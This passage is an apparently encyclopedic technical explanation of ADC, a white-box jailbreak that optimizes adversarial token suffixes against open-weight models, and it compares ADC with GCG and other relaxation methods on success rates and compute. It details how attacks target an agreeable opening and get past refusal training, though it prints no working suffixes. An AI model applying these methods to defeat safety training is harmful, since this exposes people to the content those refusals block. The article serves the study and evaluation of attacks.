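# Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization (ADC): a token-level jailbreak method for language models

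## The search problem and the methods before ADC

Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization (ADC) is a method for finding jailbreaks, inputs that make a safety-trained language model answer a request it would normally refuse. Hu, Yu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI introduced it in a May 2024 preprint, *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, and presented it later that year at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. ADC is a white-box attack, meaning that it requires access to the model's weights and gradients, which in practice limits it to open-weight models such as Llama 2. It looks for 20 tokens to put after the request, and it searches among blends of tokens, whereas the best-known earlier attack swaps one token for another.

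### Tokens, the suffix and the loss

A language model reads text as tokens, short chunks drawn from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The number of entries in the vocabulary is written V, and for Llama 2 it is 32,000. Each token corresponds to a one-hot vector of length V, with a 1 at that token's place in the list and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this vector by the model's embedding matrix selects one row, the token's embedding, which the rest of the network uses. Looking up the row directly would give the same embedding, but as Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins point out in *ADAPT* (2026), only the multiplication has a derivative, which gradient-based attacks on text need.

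The attacker leaves the request x alone and controls only the adversarial suffix z, the 20 tokens that follow it. The goal is to make the model open its answer with a chosen target response y, which is m tokens long. The loss measures how far the model is from doing so:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\sum_{k=1}^{m} \log p\left(y_k \mid x, z, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}\right)$$

Each term is the cross-entropy for one target token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that token given the request, the suffix and the earlier target tokens. If a three-token target gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the loss is about 0.90, and the model produces the whole target about 40% of the time. When the loss is near zero, the model almost always produces the whole target.

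The usual target is an agreeable opening, "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the token-swapping attack that serves as ADC's baseline. They argued that targeting one complete harmful answer would be too strict, since many different answers would comply, and would tie the suffix to a single request. They considered "Sure" alone too loose, because a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also score well.

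A model that begins its answer to a harmful request with a few agreeable words often goes on to complete it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) traced this to safety training, which mostly changes the first few tokens of the output in the Llama and Gemma models they studied. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful output in 68.6% of cases, but in only 2.1% when the researchers made it start with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they ​supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer instead, the safety-trained models completed it more than half the time.

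Producing the target opening is only a stand-in for a jailbreak, because a model can produce it and then refuse in the next sentence. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure for GCG. Researchers therefore judge the full response separately and do not count a low loss as a jailbreak. By convention, the optimized tokens go after the request, but they can also go in front. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) reports that when GCG optimized tokens in front of the request, success rose from 45% to 60% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but fell from 94% to 71% on a Mistral model.

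### One step of GCG

With 20 positions and 32,000 choices for each, there are 32,000 to the power 20 possible suffixes, about 10 to the power 90. Nobody can enumerate them. Even the strings that differ from the current one in a single token number 639,980, and testing each takes a forward pass, one run of the model. GCG uses the gradient to decide which of these neighbours deserve a test. In the configuration that Zou and colleagues used, one step goes like this:

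1. A forward and a backward pass compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry of the 20 one-hot vectors. This gives 640,000 numbers, one for each token at each position, and a strongly negative number suggests that putting that token there would lower the loss.
2. At each position GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative gradients, which makes 5,120 possible swaps.
3. It draws 512 candidates at random from the shortlists. Each candidate is the current suffix with one token changed.
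4. It computes the true loss of all 512 by forward passes and keeps the candidate with the lowest.

GCG repeats this for up to 500 steps. It builds on two older methods. HotFlip made the swap with the best gradient score, without testing it first. AutoPrompt tested several swaps, but only at one position chosen beforehand. Zou and colleagues found that spreading the same number of tests over all positions made a large difference.

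GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates, then chooses among them by their true loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's backward pass with an estimate of the gradient that takes less compute. The estimate need not be exact because the attack still computes the true loss of every candidate.

### Why the gradient misjudges a swap

A gradient is a slope at one point. It describes what happens to the loss when the input changes slightly, whereas replacing a token moves the input all the way from one embedding to another. Xu and colleagues write GCG's ranking as a first-order Taylor estimate, with e for the current token's embedding and e′ for the candidate's:

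$$\mathcal{L}(e') \approx \mathcal{L}(e) + \nabla \mathcal{L}(e)^{\top}(e' - e)$$

The estimate extends the slope at e in a straight line to e′ and ignores any bend in between. Suppose that the loss along the path to one candidate is 2 − t + 3t², where t runs from 0 at the current token to 1 at the new one. The slope at the start is −1, so the estimated loss after the swap is 1, but the actual loss is 4. A second candidate, whose path follows 2 − 0.2t − 0.8t², has a higher estimated loss of 1.8 but an actual loss of 1.

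Xu and colleagues also object that the score multiplies direction by distance. A token whose embedding lies far away can outrank a better-aligned one because the step to it is long, and a straight-line estimate is least reliable over long steps. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on finding tokens that make models malfunction, treats GCG's large batch of candidates as a way to compensate for such errors.

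Cardoso and colleagues measured how well the gradient ranks token swaps in a related task, which was to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of the model Gemma 2 2B. They drew swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients and recorded which ones helped. Helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranks, so within this shortlist a better gradient hardly raised the odds of an improvement, though the largest improvements did cluster near the top. The experiment did not test jailbreak losses, but if they behave similarly, the gradient is useful and GCG still has to use most of its computation to correct the gradient's ranking.

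### Relaxation, and three ways back to tokens

Gradients are reliable for small changes to the input, but swapping one token for another is not a small change. Relaxation allows small changes by letting each position hold a mixture of tokens, represented by V non-negative weights that add up to 1. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, and a one-hot vector is the special case in which one token has all the weight. An optimizer can then adjust all 20 positions at once after a single forward and backward pass. *Claudini* (2026), which compares 33 attack methods, classifies GCG as discrete search and ADC as continuous relaxation.

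Zou and colleagues report anecdotally that attacks which freely adjust a model's continuous input embeddings are "relatively trivial" to construct. But chat interfaces accept text, and the optimized vectors usually don't correspond to any text. The methods before ADC differ mainly in how they get back to text.

Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA) is the oldest of the three. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* to fool text classifiers. GBDA optimizes a table of scores, one for each token at each position, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. During the search, it feeds the model random draws from a Gumbel-softmax distribution. Each draw is a mixture of tokens that gets closer to a single token as a temperature setting falls, but stays smooth enough to differentiate. To return to text,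 GBDA samples real tokens from the final probabilities, tests the result, and samples again if it fails. Some samples fail even after a successful optimization, because the smooth loss only approximates the loss on real tokens. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out a further weakness: each draw may be nearly one-hot while the underlying probabilities remain spread over many tokens, and nothing in the method makes those probabilities concentrate.

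PEZ, short for *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023), maps the embeddings back to real tokens at every step. Some earlier methods moved the embeddings and then replaced them with the nearest real tokens, so a step too small to reach a new token had no effect. PEZ avoids this by keeping a continuous copy of the embeddings, a technique from training neural networks with binary weights. At each step it finds the real tokens nearest to the copy, computes the gradient at those tokens, and applies it to the copy. Small updates accumulate until the copy is closer to a different token. At the end PEZ outputs the nearest tokens. It therefore never measures the loss on a blend of tokens. But it relies on gradients at real tokens to guide long moves, the same extrapolation that causes errors in GCG, and it doesn't test a batch of candidates to catch the mistakes as GCG does.

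Both methods did badly as jailbreaks in the comparison by Zou and colleagues. Neither made Vicuna-7B or Llama-2-7B-Chat produce any of the exact strings requested. On harmful requests, where any compliant answer counted, GBDA succeeded on 4% and PEZ on 11% with Vicuna, and neither succeeded with Llama 2. These figures can vary with tuning and scoring. Geisler and colleagues tuned GBDA over 128 configurations, scored it by matching patterns in the output, and got 40% on a Vicuna model within a minute per prompt.

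Their own method, projected gradient descent, reached 87% in that test, against 83% for GCG. It came out in February 2024, three months before the ADC preprint, whose reference list includes GBDA and PEZ but not this paper. Here the optimizer adjusts the mixture weights themselves, and two corrections follow each update:

- The simplex projection restores valid weights by subtracting one constant from every entry and setting whatever falls below zero to zero. Weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Tokens drop out of the mixture as a by-product.
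- The entropy projection limits how evenly the weight may spread. It uses the Gini index, 1 minus the sum of the squared weights, which is 0 for a single token and close to 1 for an even blend of many. When a mixture is too even, the projection pushes it away from the even blend, towards fewer tokens. The limit follows a preset schedule.

After every step, the method takes the token with the largest weight at each position, measures the loss of the resulting string, and keeps the best string so far. On one example prompt for a Falcon model, it cut the options at each position from about 65,000 to about 10. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which reuses the procedure, also converts the chosen tokens to text and back to tokens, because this conversion can change them.

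Most of the gain over GBDA came from optimizing the weights directly. The entropy projection lowered the average loss only from 0.085 to 0.078, with standard errors of about 0.01. The search could still go many steps without finding a better real string, even though the mixtures kept changing.

### The rounding problem

That stalling has a geometric cause. Rounding replaces a mixture with the nearest one-hot vector, the one for the token with the most weight. Hu and colleagues found that rounding the result of an unconstrained search raises the loss sharply, because such a search usually ends in dense mixtures, which spread their weight over many tokens and are not near any single one.

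A made-up vocabulary of five tokens shows the effect. Each embedding is a single number, and the loss is the square of whatever number the model receives, so an input of 0 is ideal.

| Token | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4 | −2 | −3 | 2 | −4 |
| Loss if used alone | 16 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 16 |
| Weights, dense mixture | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Weights, sparse mixture | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

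The dense mixture has an average of exactly 0 and so a loss of 0, which no single token can reach. Its heaviest token is A, so rounding raises the loss to 16, the highest in this vocabulary. Rounding moves the mixture a distance of 0.79 to the one-hot vector for A, more than half the 1.41 between two different tokens. The sparse mixture has an average of 1.6 and a higher loss before rounding, 2.56. But it is only 0.14 from token D, and rounding raises its loss to 4, the lowest of any single token.

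A real suffix has 20 such positions, and all of them change together. Real embeddings also have far more than one dimension, which leaves more room for good blends that resemble no token. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) searched for continuous prompts that made GPT-2 do a classification task well while their nearest tokens spelled out unrelated text chosen in advance. Across five tasks, they found such prompts, typically with a loss of less than 2% in accuracy. They searched for these prompts deliberately, and the vectors could lie anywhere, not only among mixtures of tokens. Still, the result makes it hard to treat the nearest tokens as a summary of what a continuous prompt does.

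Rounding a sparse mixture of tokens to a single token changes it little, but requiring sparsity from the first step would prevent the small adjustments that made relaxation attractive. ADC starts with dense mixtures and makes them sparser as the model gets more of the target response right.

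## How ADC turns mixtures back into tokens

An ADC search begins with 20 dense mixtures, one for each position in the suffix. To make each one, the method draws V random numbers from a normal distribution and passes them through a softmax. With 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, even the heaviest token starts with only about 0.1% of the weight. The search then runs for at most 5,000 steps. Hu and colleagues define one step as follows:

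1. A forward pass on the request, the mixtures and the target response gives the loss. A backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to all 640,000 weights.
2. The optimizer moves every weight without any constraint. Some weights may become negative, and the weights at a position may no longer add up to 1.
3. The method cuts each mixture to its S largest entries and rescales them to add up to 1. S depends on how many target tokens the model got wrong in the forward pass.
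4. It rounds each mixture to its heaviest token and tests whether the resulting string jailbreaks the model. If it does, the search stops.

If the test fails, the method discards the rounded string and starts the next step from the cut mixtures. The cut always keeps the heaviest entry at each position, so it doesn't change which string the method tests in the same step. When S is small, the cut makes the inputs to the next forward and backward pass close to real tokens, so the gradient is more relevant to the strings the attack can use.

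### The cut

Suppose that the vocabulary has five tokens and that an update has left one position with the entries in the first row below.

| Token | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the update | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Cut to S = 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Cut to S = 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Cut to S = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For S = 2, the method keeps 0.9 and 0.6, sets the rest to zero, and divides both by their sum, 1.5. If S is large enough to include a negative entry, it replaces that entry with zero before rescaling. It also adds 0.000001 to every entry it keeps to prevent division by zero.

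ADC's result is usually not the closest mixture with S tokens. For S = 2, the closest one gives A 0.65 and C 0.35. Hu and colleagues chose the simpler operation because the closest mixture might be hard to compute and might not be unique. But Kyrillidis, Becker and colleagues had already proved in *Sparse projections onto the simplex* (2012) that finding it exactly takes little computation. Their method keeps the same S entries as ADC but applies the simplex projection to them, which subtracts a constant instead of rescaling. They proved that the largest entries belong in the answer by showing that if a mixture gave weight to a token with a smaller entry and none to a token with a larger one, moving that weight to the second token would bring the mixture closer to the original.

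Speed is therefore a weak reason for rescaling, but the two operations behave differently. Rescaling keeps the 3 to 2 ratio between A and C, while subtraction shifts weight towards A. Subtraction can also remove tokens that the limit would have allowed. With S = 4, it would drop D from the example, whereas rescaling would leave D with about 5% of the weight. Because ADC rescales, S alone controls how quickly tokens drop out. Hu and colleagues report that their version works well, but they don't compare it with the exact one.

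### How many tokens to keep

The rule for S in the NeurIPS paper counts errors on the target response:

$$S = \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[\,y_k \text{ is mispredicted}\,]\right)$$

A target token counts as mispredicted when the model gives some other token a higher probability at that position. In the forward pass, the model predicts each target token given the correct earlier ones, so a mistake on the first token doesn't necessarily cause mistakes on the rest.

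S is rarely a whole number, so the method allows one extra token at some of the 20 positions, chosen at random. When S is 2.72, the number of positions with an extra token is 0.72 times 20, rounded to 14, so 14 positions keep three tokens and 6 keep two.

| Target tokens wrong | S | What the 20 positions keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | one token each |
| 1 | 2.72 | 14 keep 3, 6 keep 2 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 8 keep 8, 12 keep 7 |
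| 3 | 20.09 | 2 keep 21, 18 keep 20 |
| 5 | 148.41 | 8 keep 149, 12 keep 148 |
| 10 | 22,026 | about two thirds of the vocabulary |
| 11 | 59,874 | everything, since V is only 32,000 |

Each corrected error divides S by about 2.7. With a long target, the early search can use the whole vocabulary, and the last three corrections reduce each position from about 20 tokens to one. With a target of ten tokens or fewer, the method excludes some of the vocabulary from the start.

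The limit can also loosen. When S falls to 1, cutting the mixture changes the input, and the model may then mispredict a target token that it had predicted correctly from the mixture. ADC counts that error on the next forward pass, and S rises again. Tokens cut earlier can return because the optimizer updates all 32,000 weights at a position, including those at zero. Projected gradient descent follows a preset schedule, which does not respond to errors. A later implementation of ADC in *Claudini* still sets the limit from the error count, but averages the count over steps and uses powers of 2 instead of e.

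Hu and colleagues tested the rule by replacing it with a fixed S. They used the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a test set that Zou and colleagues released with GCG. The figures are attack success rates (ASR), the share of requests where a classifier judged that the model complied.

| Sparsity | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| S = 1 throughout | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| S = 2 throughout | 98.8% | 62.3% |
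| S = 3 throughout | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive rule | 99.8% | 96.2% |

On Vicuna, any setting that allows mixtures succeeds on almost every request. On Llama 2, the choice of S matters much more. With S = 1, the search computes gradients only at real tokens, much like PEZ, and succeeds on 29.0% of requests. S = 2 does better, but S = 3 never succeeds. A likely reason is that a fixed S of 3 never requires the search to choose one token per position, so rounding can discard up to two thirds of the weight at every position, even at the end of the search.

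These results are good evidence for changing S during the search, but weaker evidence for tying S to the number of errors. Hu and colleagues did not test a schedule that goes from dense to sparse at a fixed pace, and such a schedule might have done as well.

### The earlier rule

In the May 2024 preprint, Hu and colleagues used a different rule. They took the exponential of the loss on each target token and averaged the results. Since the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, this is the average of 1 divided by the probability:

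$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \exp(\ell_k) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1}{p_k}$$

The preprint rule has a natural starting point. If the model spreads its guesses evenly over the vocabulary, every probability is 1/V and S equals V, so the method cuts nothing. The trouble comes later, because one very unlikely token can dominate the average. With ten target tokens, the two rules give quite different limits:

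| Probabilities of the ten target tokens | S in the preprint | S in the NeurIPS paper |
|---|---|---|
| One at 0.001, nine at 0.9 | 101 | at most 2.72 |
| All at 0.9 | 1.11 | 1 |
| All at 0.4, each behind another token at 0.5 | 2.5 | 22,026 |

In the first case, the model has nearly the whole target right, but the preprint rule still allows about 101 tokens at each position, and rounding such a mixture can change it drastically. The later rule allows two or three. In the third case, every target token is a close second to the model's top prediction, which counts as near success under the preprint rule and complete failure under the later one. The later rule is therefore stricter only when most of the target is already right.

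The NeurIPS paper's explanation of fractional limits still uses the old formula, S = exp(loss). In its example, S = 1.2, so 4 of the 20 positions keep two tokens and 16 keep one. S can be 1.2 under the old rule, when every target token has a probability of about 0.83, but not under the new rule, where S jumps from 1 to 2.72.

Between the two versions, ADC's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 77.7% to 96.2%. The new rule is a plausible cause, since both versions use the same learning rate, momentum, number of starts and GCG baseline, but Hu and colleagues don't attribute the rise to it or compare the two rules directly in either version. On Zephyr R2D2, a model trained to resist this type of attack, the success rate of ADC+, the variant that finishes with GCG, fell from 35.0% to 26.5%.

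### Why ADC does not use a softmax

Because of the cut, ADC must repair the weights after every update. A common way to avoid such repairs, used by GBDA, is to optimize unrestricted scores and compute the weights from them with a softmax. The weights are then always positive and add up to 1. ADC uses a softmax only to create the starting mixtures, then updates the weights directly. Hu and colleagues argue that a softmax would make it hard to raise a token's weight again once it was small.

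The argument follows from the derivative of the softmax. Raising the score of token k raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial w_k} = z_i\left(\mathbb{1}[i=k] - z_k\right)$$

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. By the chain rule, the gradient on the score of token k is the sum of each g times the matching derivative:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = \sum_i g_i\, z_i\left(\mathbb{1}[i=k] - z_k\right) = z_k\left(g_k - \sum_i z_i g_i\right)$$

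The bracket is the difference between g for token k and the weighted average of g over the mixture, and the factor in front is the token's current weight. Suppose two tokens are equally promising, each with g 5 below the average, but one has a weight of 0.5 and the other 0.0001. The gradients on their scores are −2.5 and −0.0005, so the optimizer pushes the first token 5,000 times as hard only because it already has more weight. Without a softmax, each token gets its full g, whatever its weight.

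The same formula appears in reinforcement learning, where the scores determine how often a system chooses each action. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three actions whose rewards are 5, 4 and 4. If the system picks the best action 0.2% of the time, its average reward is almost 1 below the maximum, but the gradient on that action's score is only about 0.002. Mei and colleagues prove in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (2020) that optimizing an average reward through a softmax is unavoidably sensitive to the starting point, which they call a "softmax gravity well".

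But a small gradient doesn't necessarily stop the search permanently. Mei and colleagues also prove that, in the simple setting with exact gradients, softmax updates eventually reach the best action. Their bound on the remaining gap is 1/(c²t), where t is the number of steps and c is the lowest probability the best action ever has. If c is 0.002, the bound is 250,000 times as large as it would be if c were 1. The proof assumes the objective is a weighted average of fixed rewards, and a jailbreak loss is far more complicated.

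ADC's cut sets some weights to exactly zero, which does not happen in the reinforcement learning example. With a softmax, the gradient on those tokens' scores would also be exactly zero, so the tokens could not regain weight. A softmax is therefore least suitable when the method also makes hard cuts.

Hu and colleagues reject a second parameterization on the same grounds. It divides the absolute value of each score by the sum of the absolute values. Here their argument is weaker, since the gradient on a score becomes

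$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_k} = \frac{\operatorname{sign}(w_k)}{\sum_j |w_j|}\left(g_k - \sum_i z_i g_i\right)$$

and no longer contains the token's weight. A small weight can recover normally. Only an exact zero causes trouble, because software usually takes the derivative of the absolute value there to be zero. Hu and colleagues did not run ADC with either parameterization, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

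### Momentum, learning rate and random starts

Removing the softmax lets tokens return, but the optimizer still has to find the right ones. The relaxed loss has many local minima, mixtures that no small change improves, and Hu and colleagues say most of them are poor jailbreaks. They chose a momentum optimizer with an unusually large step to get out of them. In its usual form, this optimizer keeps a running total of past gradients, v, and moves the weights by that total:

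$$v \leftarrow 0.99\,v + g, \qquad z \leftarrow z - 10\,v$$

ADC keeps the momentum at 0.99 and the learning rate at 10 for the whole search. The momentum sets how slowly old gradients fade, and at 0.99 a gradient still has half its influence after 69 steps. The learning rate sets how far the weights move.

The running total separates steady signals from erratic ones. Suppose the gradient favours one token by 0.02 at every step, while a second token gets 0.5 at one step and −0.5 at the next. Without momentum, the second token leads at every other step. With momentum of 0.99, the first token's total grows towards 2, while the second token's contributions largely cancel and its total never exceeds 0.5. ADC is likely to produce erratic gradients, since all 20 positions change at once and the cut then changes them again. Hu and colleagues similarly explain that the gradient at a single point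 may not be very helpful under a sparsity limit, and that momentum adds information from earlier steps.

They varied each setting on AdvBench while keeping the other at its default:

| Setting | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum 0 | 4.0% | 11.9% |
| Momentum 0.5 | 27.7% | 38.1% |
| Momentum 0.9 | 94.2% | 99.8% |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 83.8% | 92.3% |
| Learning rate 1 | 95.0% | 99.8% |
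| Learning rate 100 | 96.2% | 98.8% |
| Defaults (momentum 0.99, learning rate 10) | 96.2% | 99.8% |

Without momentum, ADC almost never works on Llama 2. But momentum also makes the steps longer, which could explain the gain. When the gradient stays the same, the running total at momentum 0.99 grows to 100 times a single gradient. A learning rate of 0.1 with momentum 0.99 therefore moves the weights as far in the long run as a learning rate of 10 with no momentum. Yet in the table, the first combination succeeds on 83.8% of requests for Llama 2 and the second on 4.0%. Step length can't explain that gap, so most of the benefit probably comes from combining gradients over many steps.

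The learning rate matters much less. The success rate on Llama 2 varies by 1.2 points between learning rates of 1 and 100, or about six requests out of 520. Differences that small could be chance, since Hu and colleagues ran each experiment only once because repeating them all would have been expensive. The cut may explain why raising the rate from 10 to 100 changes so little. After a very long step, the old mixture contributes almost nothing to the new entries. Rescaling then removes their overall size, so a step ten times longer gives nearly the same mixture. The drop at 0.1 may occur because short steps get stuck in local minima, or because the slower search runs out of its 5,000 steps.

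A large fixed step works less well near the end of the search, when the loss is low and progress requires small adjustments. Hu and colleagues found that ADC converges more slowly there. Lowering the learning rate over time would have added more settings to tune, so they preferred to use GCG for the last part of the search in ADC+.

Even with momentum and long steps, a search can fail if it starts from an unlucky point. ADC therefore runs 16 searches in parallel, each from different random mixtures, and stops them all as soon as one finds a jailbreak. Hu and colleagues chose 16 so that the maximum computation would be close to GCG's. They did not measure how the success rate changes with fewer starts.

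## Success rate and cost compared with GCG

In 2024, Hu and colleagues compared ADC with GCG on open-weight models from 2023 and early 2024, none larger than 14 billion parameters. They matched ADC's maximum computation to GCG's, so how fair the comparison is depends on how they counted computation.

### Counting the passes

Hu and colleagues measure computation in forward passes and count each backward pass as one forward pass. Each GCG step takes 512 forward passes to test its candidates, plus a forward and a backward pass to compute the gradient, for a total of 514 passes per step and 257,000 over 500 steps. For each start, an ADC step takes three passes, with one forward and one backward on the mixtures and one forward to test the rounded string. With 16 starts and 5,000 steps, the maximum is 240,000 passes, or 93% of GCG's total.

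The paper gives GCG's total as 2.57 million, but this must be a mistake. With that total, ADC would need about 9% as much computation as GCG, but the paper reports 93%. *Faster-GCG* (2024), which proposes a more efficient version of GCG, also puts the original at about 256,000 evaluations per request.

ADC+ is a two-stage version of ADC that uses less compute. It first runs ADC from 8 starting points instead of 16. If none produces a jailbreak within 5,000 steps, it runs 100 steps of GCG from the result with the lowest loss. The first stage takes at most 8 × 5,000 × 3 = 120,000 passes and the second takes 100 × 514 = 51,400. The maximum total is 171,400 passes, 67% of GCG's total.

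These percentages depend on the price of a backward pass. ADC runs one for every two forward passes, while GCG runs one for every 513. Researchers who estimate the cost of training usually count a backward pass as two forward passes, and that would change the comparison:

| Maximum passes per request | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward pass counted as one | 257,000 | 240,000 (93%) | 171,400 (67%) |
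| Backward pass counted as two | 257,500 | 320,000 (124%) | 211,500 (82%) |

The lower compute estimate, which counts a backward pass as about one forward pass, is defensible here. In training, a backward pass computes gradients for both the model's weights and the signals passing between its layers, and each takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. An attack doesn't change the weights, so it needs only the gradients for the signals.

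Counting each test of a rounded string as a single pass favors ADC. One pass can show whether the model would open with the target response, but a full test requires generating an answer and running a classifier on it. Hu and colleagues don't report how often ADC ran full tests, so running times are a useful check on the count.

### Harmful requests

The main comparison uses the 520 requests in AdvBench. Hu and colleagues let the model generate up to 512 tokens and scored the answer with a classifier from *HarmBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024). The classifier counts any clear attempt to comply as a success, even if the answer contains mistakes. So a high attack success rate (ASR) shows that the model's refusal training often failed, but the answers may not have been useful.

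The times below are averages per request on one A100 graphics processor. The last column gives the share of searches that passed the stopping test before reaching the step limit.

| Model | Method | ASR | Minutes | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | GCG | 53.8% | 20.6 | 53.3% |
| | ADC | 96.2% | 11.1 | 95.8% |
| | ADC+ | 96.5% | 8.2 | 96.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 99.4% | 3.0 | 98.3% |
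| | ADC | 99.8% | 2.3 | 99.8% |
| | ADC+ | 99.8% | 1.6 | 99.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | GCG | 98.1% | 13.2 | 68.3% |
| | ADC | 99.8% | 7.9 | 92.1% |
| | ADC+ | 98.8% | 6.1 | 97.5% |

The methods' success rates differ clearly only on Llama 2, where ADC succeeded on 500 requests and GCG on 280. Hu and colleagues report no error bars, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 220 requests. Chance could easily explain the two-request gap between ADC and GCG on Vicuna, and ADC+'s two-request lead over ADC on Llama 2.

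Zephyr is a poor test of a jailbreak because its developers did not train it to avoid harmful answers. When Mazeika and colleagues gave it 200 harmful requests without any attack, it complied with 83.0%. This probably also explains why the classifier accepted 98.1% of Zephyr's answers under GCG although only 68.3% of the searches stopped early. The stopping test seems to have been stricter than the classifier alone. It may also have required the answer to begin with the target opening, and Zephyr can comply without using that opening.

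ADC saved time over GCG mainly by succeeding more often, because a search stops early when it succeeds. A full-length search takes nearly the same amount of computation with either method. ADC+ took at most about half as long as GCG on all three models.

Hu and colleagues ran GCG themselves for this test. Their baseline looks sound, since its 53.8% success rate on Llama 2 is close to the 56% that Zou and colleagues reported for the first 100 requests. GCG can do better on Llama 2 when it optimizes one suffix for many requests. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, a suffix optimized on 25 requests together worked on 84% of new ones. But when Mazeika and colleagues tried that variant on their own requests, it succeeded on only 20.0%, less than GCG did when it optimized a separate suffix for each request.

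ADC's lead over GCG may not hold for other models and measures. In a 2026 comparison at equal compute, *Claudini* reports almost the same average loss for ADC (4.47) and GCG (4.43).

### One classifier to stop and to score

In the AdvBench test, the classifier that scored the final answers also helped decide when a search could stop. Mazeika and colleagues forbid this in their benchmark and supply a second classifier, built on a different model, for attacks that check their own progress. An attack that uses the scoring classifier for these checks can stop at an answer the classifier wrongly accepts, which then counts as a success. The scoring classifier agreed with human judgments 93.2% of the time.

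GCG used the same classifier in the same way, but it had fewer chances to benefit from the classifier's errors. ADC rounds and tests a string from each of its 16 starts at every step, for up to 80,000 tests per request. If GCG tests the suffix it keeps after each step, it gets at most 500. If each failed attempt had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of passing the stopping test, GCG would have a 0.5% chance of a false success on a request it could not solve, and ADC would have a 55% chance.

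The real effect is probably much smaller. Many of ADC's 80,000 strings are nearly identical, so the classifier's mistakes on them would not be independent. A stopping test that also required the target opening would reject most refusals regardless of the classifier's result. Hu and colleagues don't report AdvBench scores from a second classifier, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Testing thousands of different strings on the model can also produce more genuine successes, since a string with a mediocre loss sometimes works. Some of ADC's lead on Llama 2 could therefore come from frequent testing rather than from reaching lower losses than GCG.

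### Exact strings and the end of the search

A second AdvBench test contains 574 harmful strings. An attack succeeds only if the model outputs the target string exactly, so scoring requires no classifier. Zou and colleagues report that the strings range from 3 to 44 tokens and average 16.

| Model | GCG | ADC | ADC+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.3% (18.8 min) | 32.6% (21.5 min) | 75.4% (13.9 min) |
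| Vicuna-7B | 90.6% (5.8 min) | 99.0% (3.2 min) | 100.0% (2.0 min) |
| Zephyr-7B | 52.4% (13.7 min) | 92.9% (7.1 min) | 98.4% (4.8 min) |

ADC's large lead over GCG on Zephyr is more meaningful when the target is an exact string than when it is a harmful request, because a model that readily complies with requests won't necessarily produce a particular string. On Llama 2, however, ADC does worse than GCG. It also takes longer, because two thirds of its searches run to the end.

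ADC+ reverses that result with 8 starts instead of 16, followed by 100 steps of GCG. If 8 starts solve no more strings than 16 do, the first stage of ADC+ solves at most 32.6% of the strings, so the GCG stage must solve at least 63% of the rest. GCG alone, with five times as many steps, solves 41.3% of the whole set, including the easy strings.

ADC and GCG seem to suit different stages of the search. ADC gets close to a solution, but its large fixed step makes the last corrections hard. GCG handles small corrections well but does much worse when it has to run the whole search. The GCG stage adds almost nothing on harmful requests, where the last corrections matter less because a model may comply without producing the target opening word for word.

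Figures from the May 2024 preprint fit this explanation. Hu and colleagues reported success rates there of 15.5% for ADC and 72.4% for ADC+ on Llama 2 strings. ADC's rate more than doubled in the later version, but ADC+'s rose by only three percentage points. GCG was already solving most of the strings that the earlier ADC had missed. Hu and colleagues did not test whether lowering ADC's learning rate near the end would work as well as switching to GCG.

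The GCG baseline is less certain in this test. Zou and colleagues reported a 57% success rate against Llama 2 on the first 100 strings, while Hu and colleagues got 41.3% on the full set. The later strings may be harder, or the two implementations may differ. ADC+ scores higher than both figures, while ADC alone is further behind the higher one.

### HarmBench

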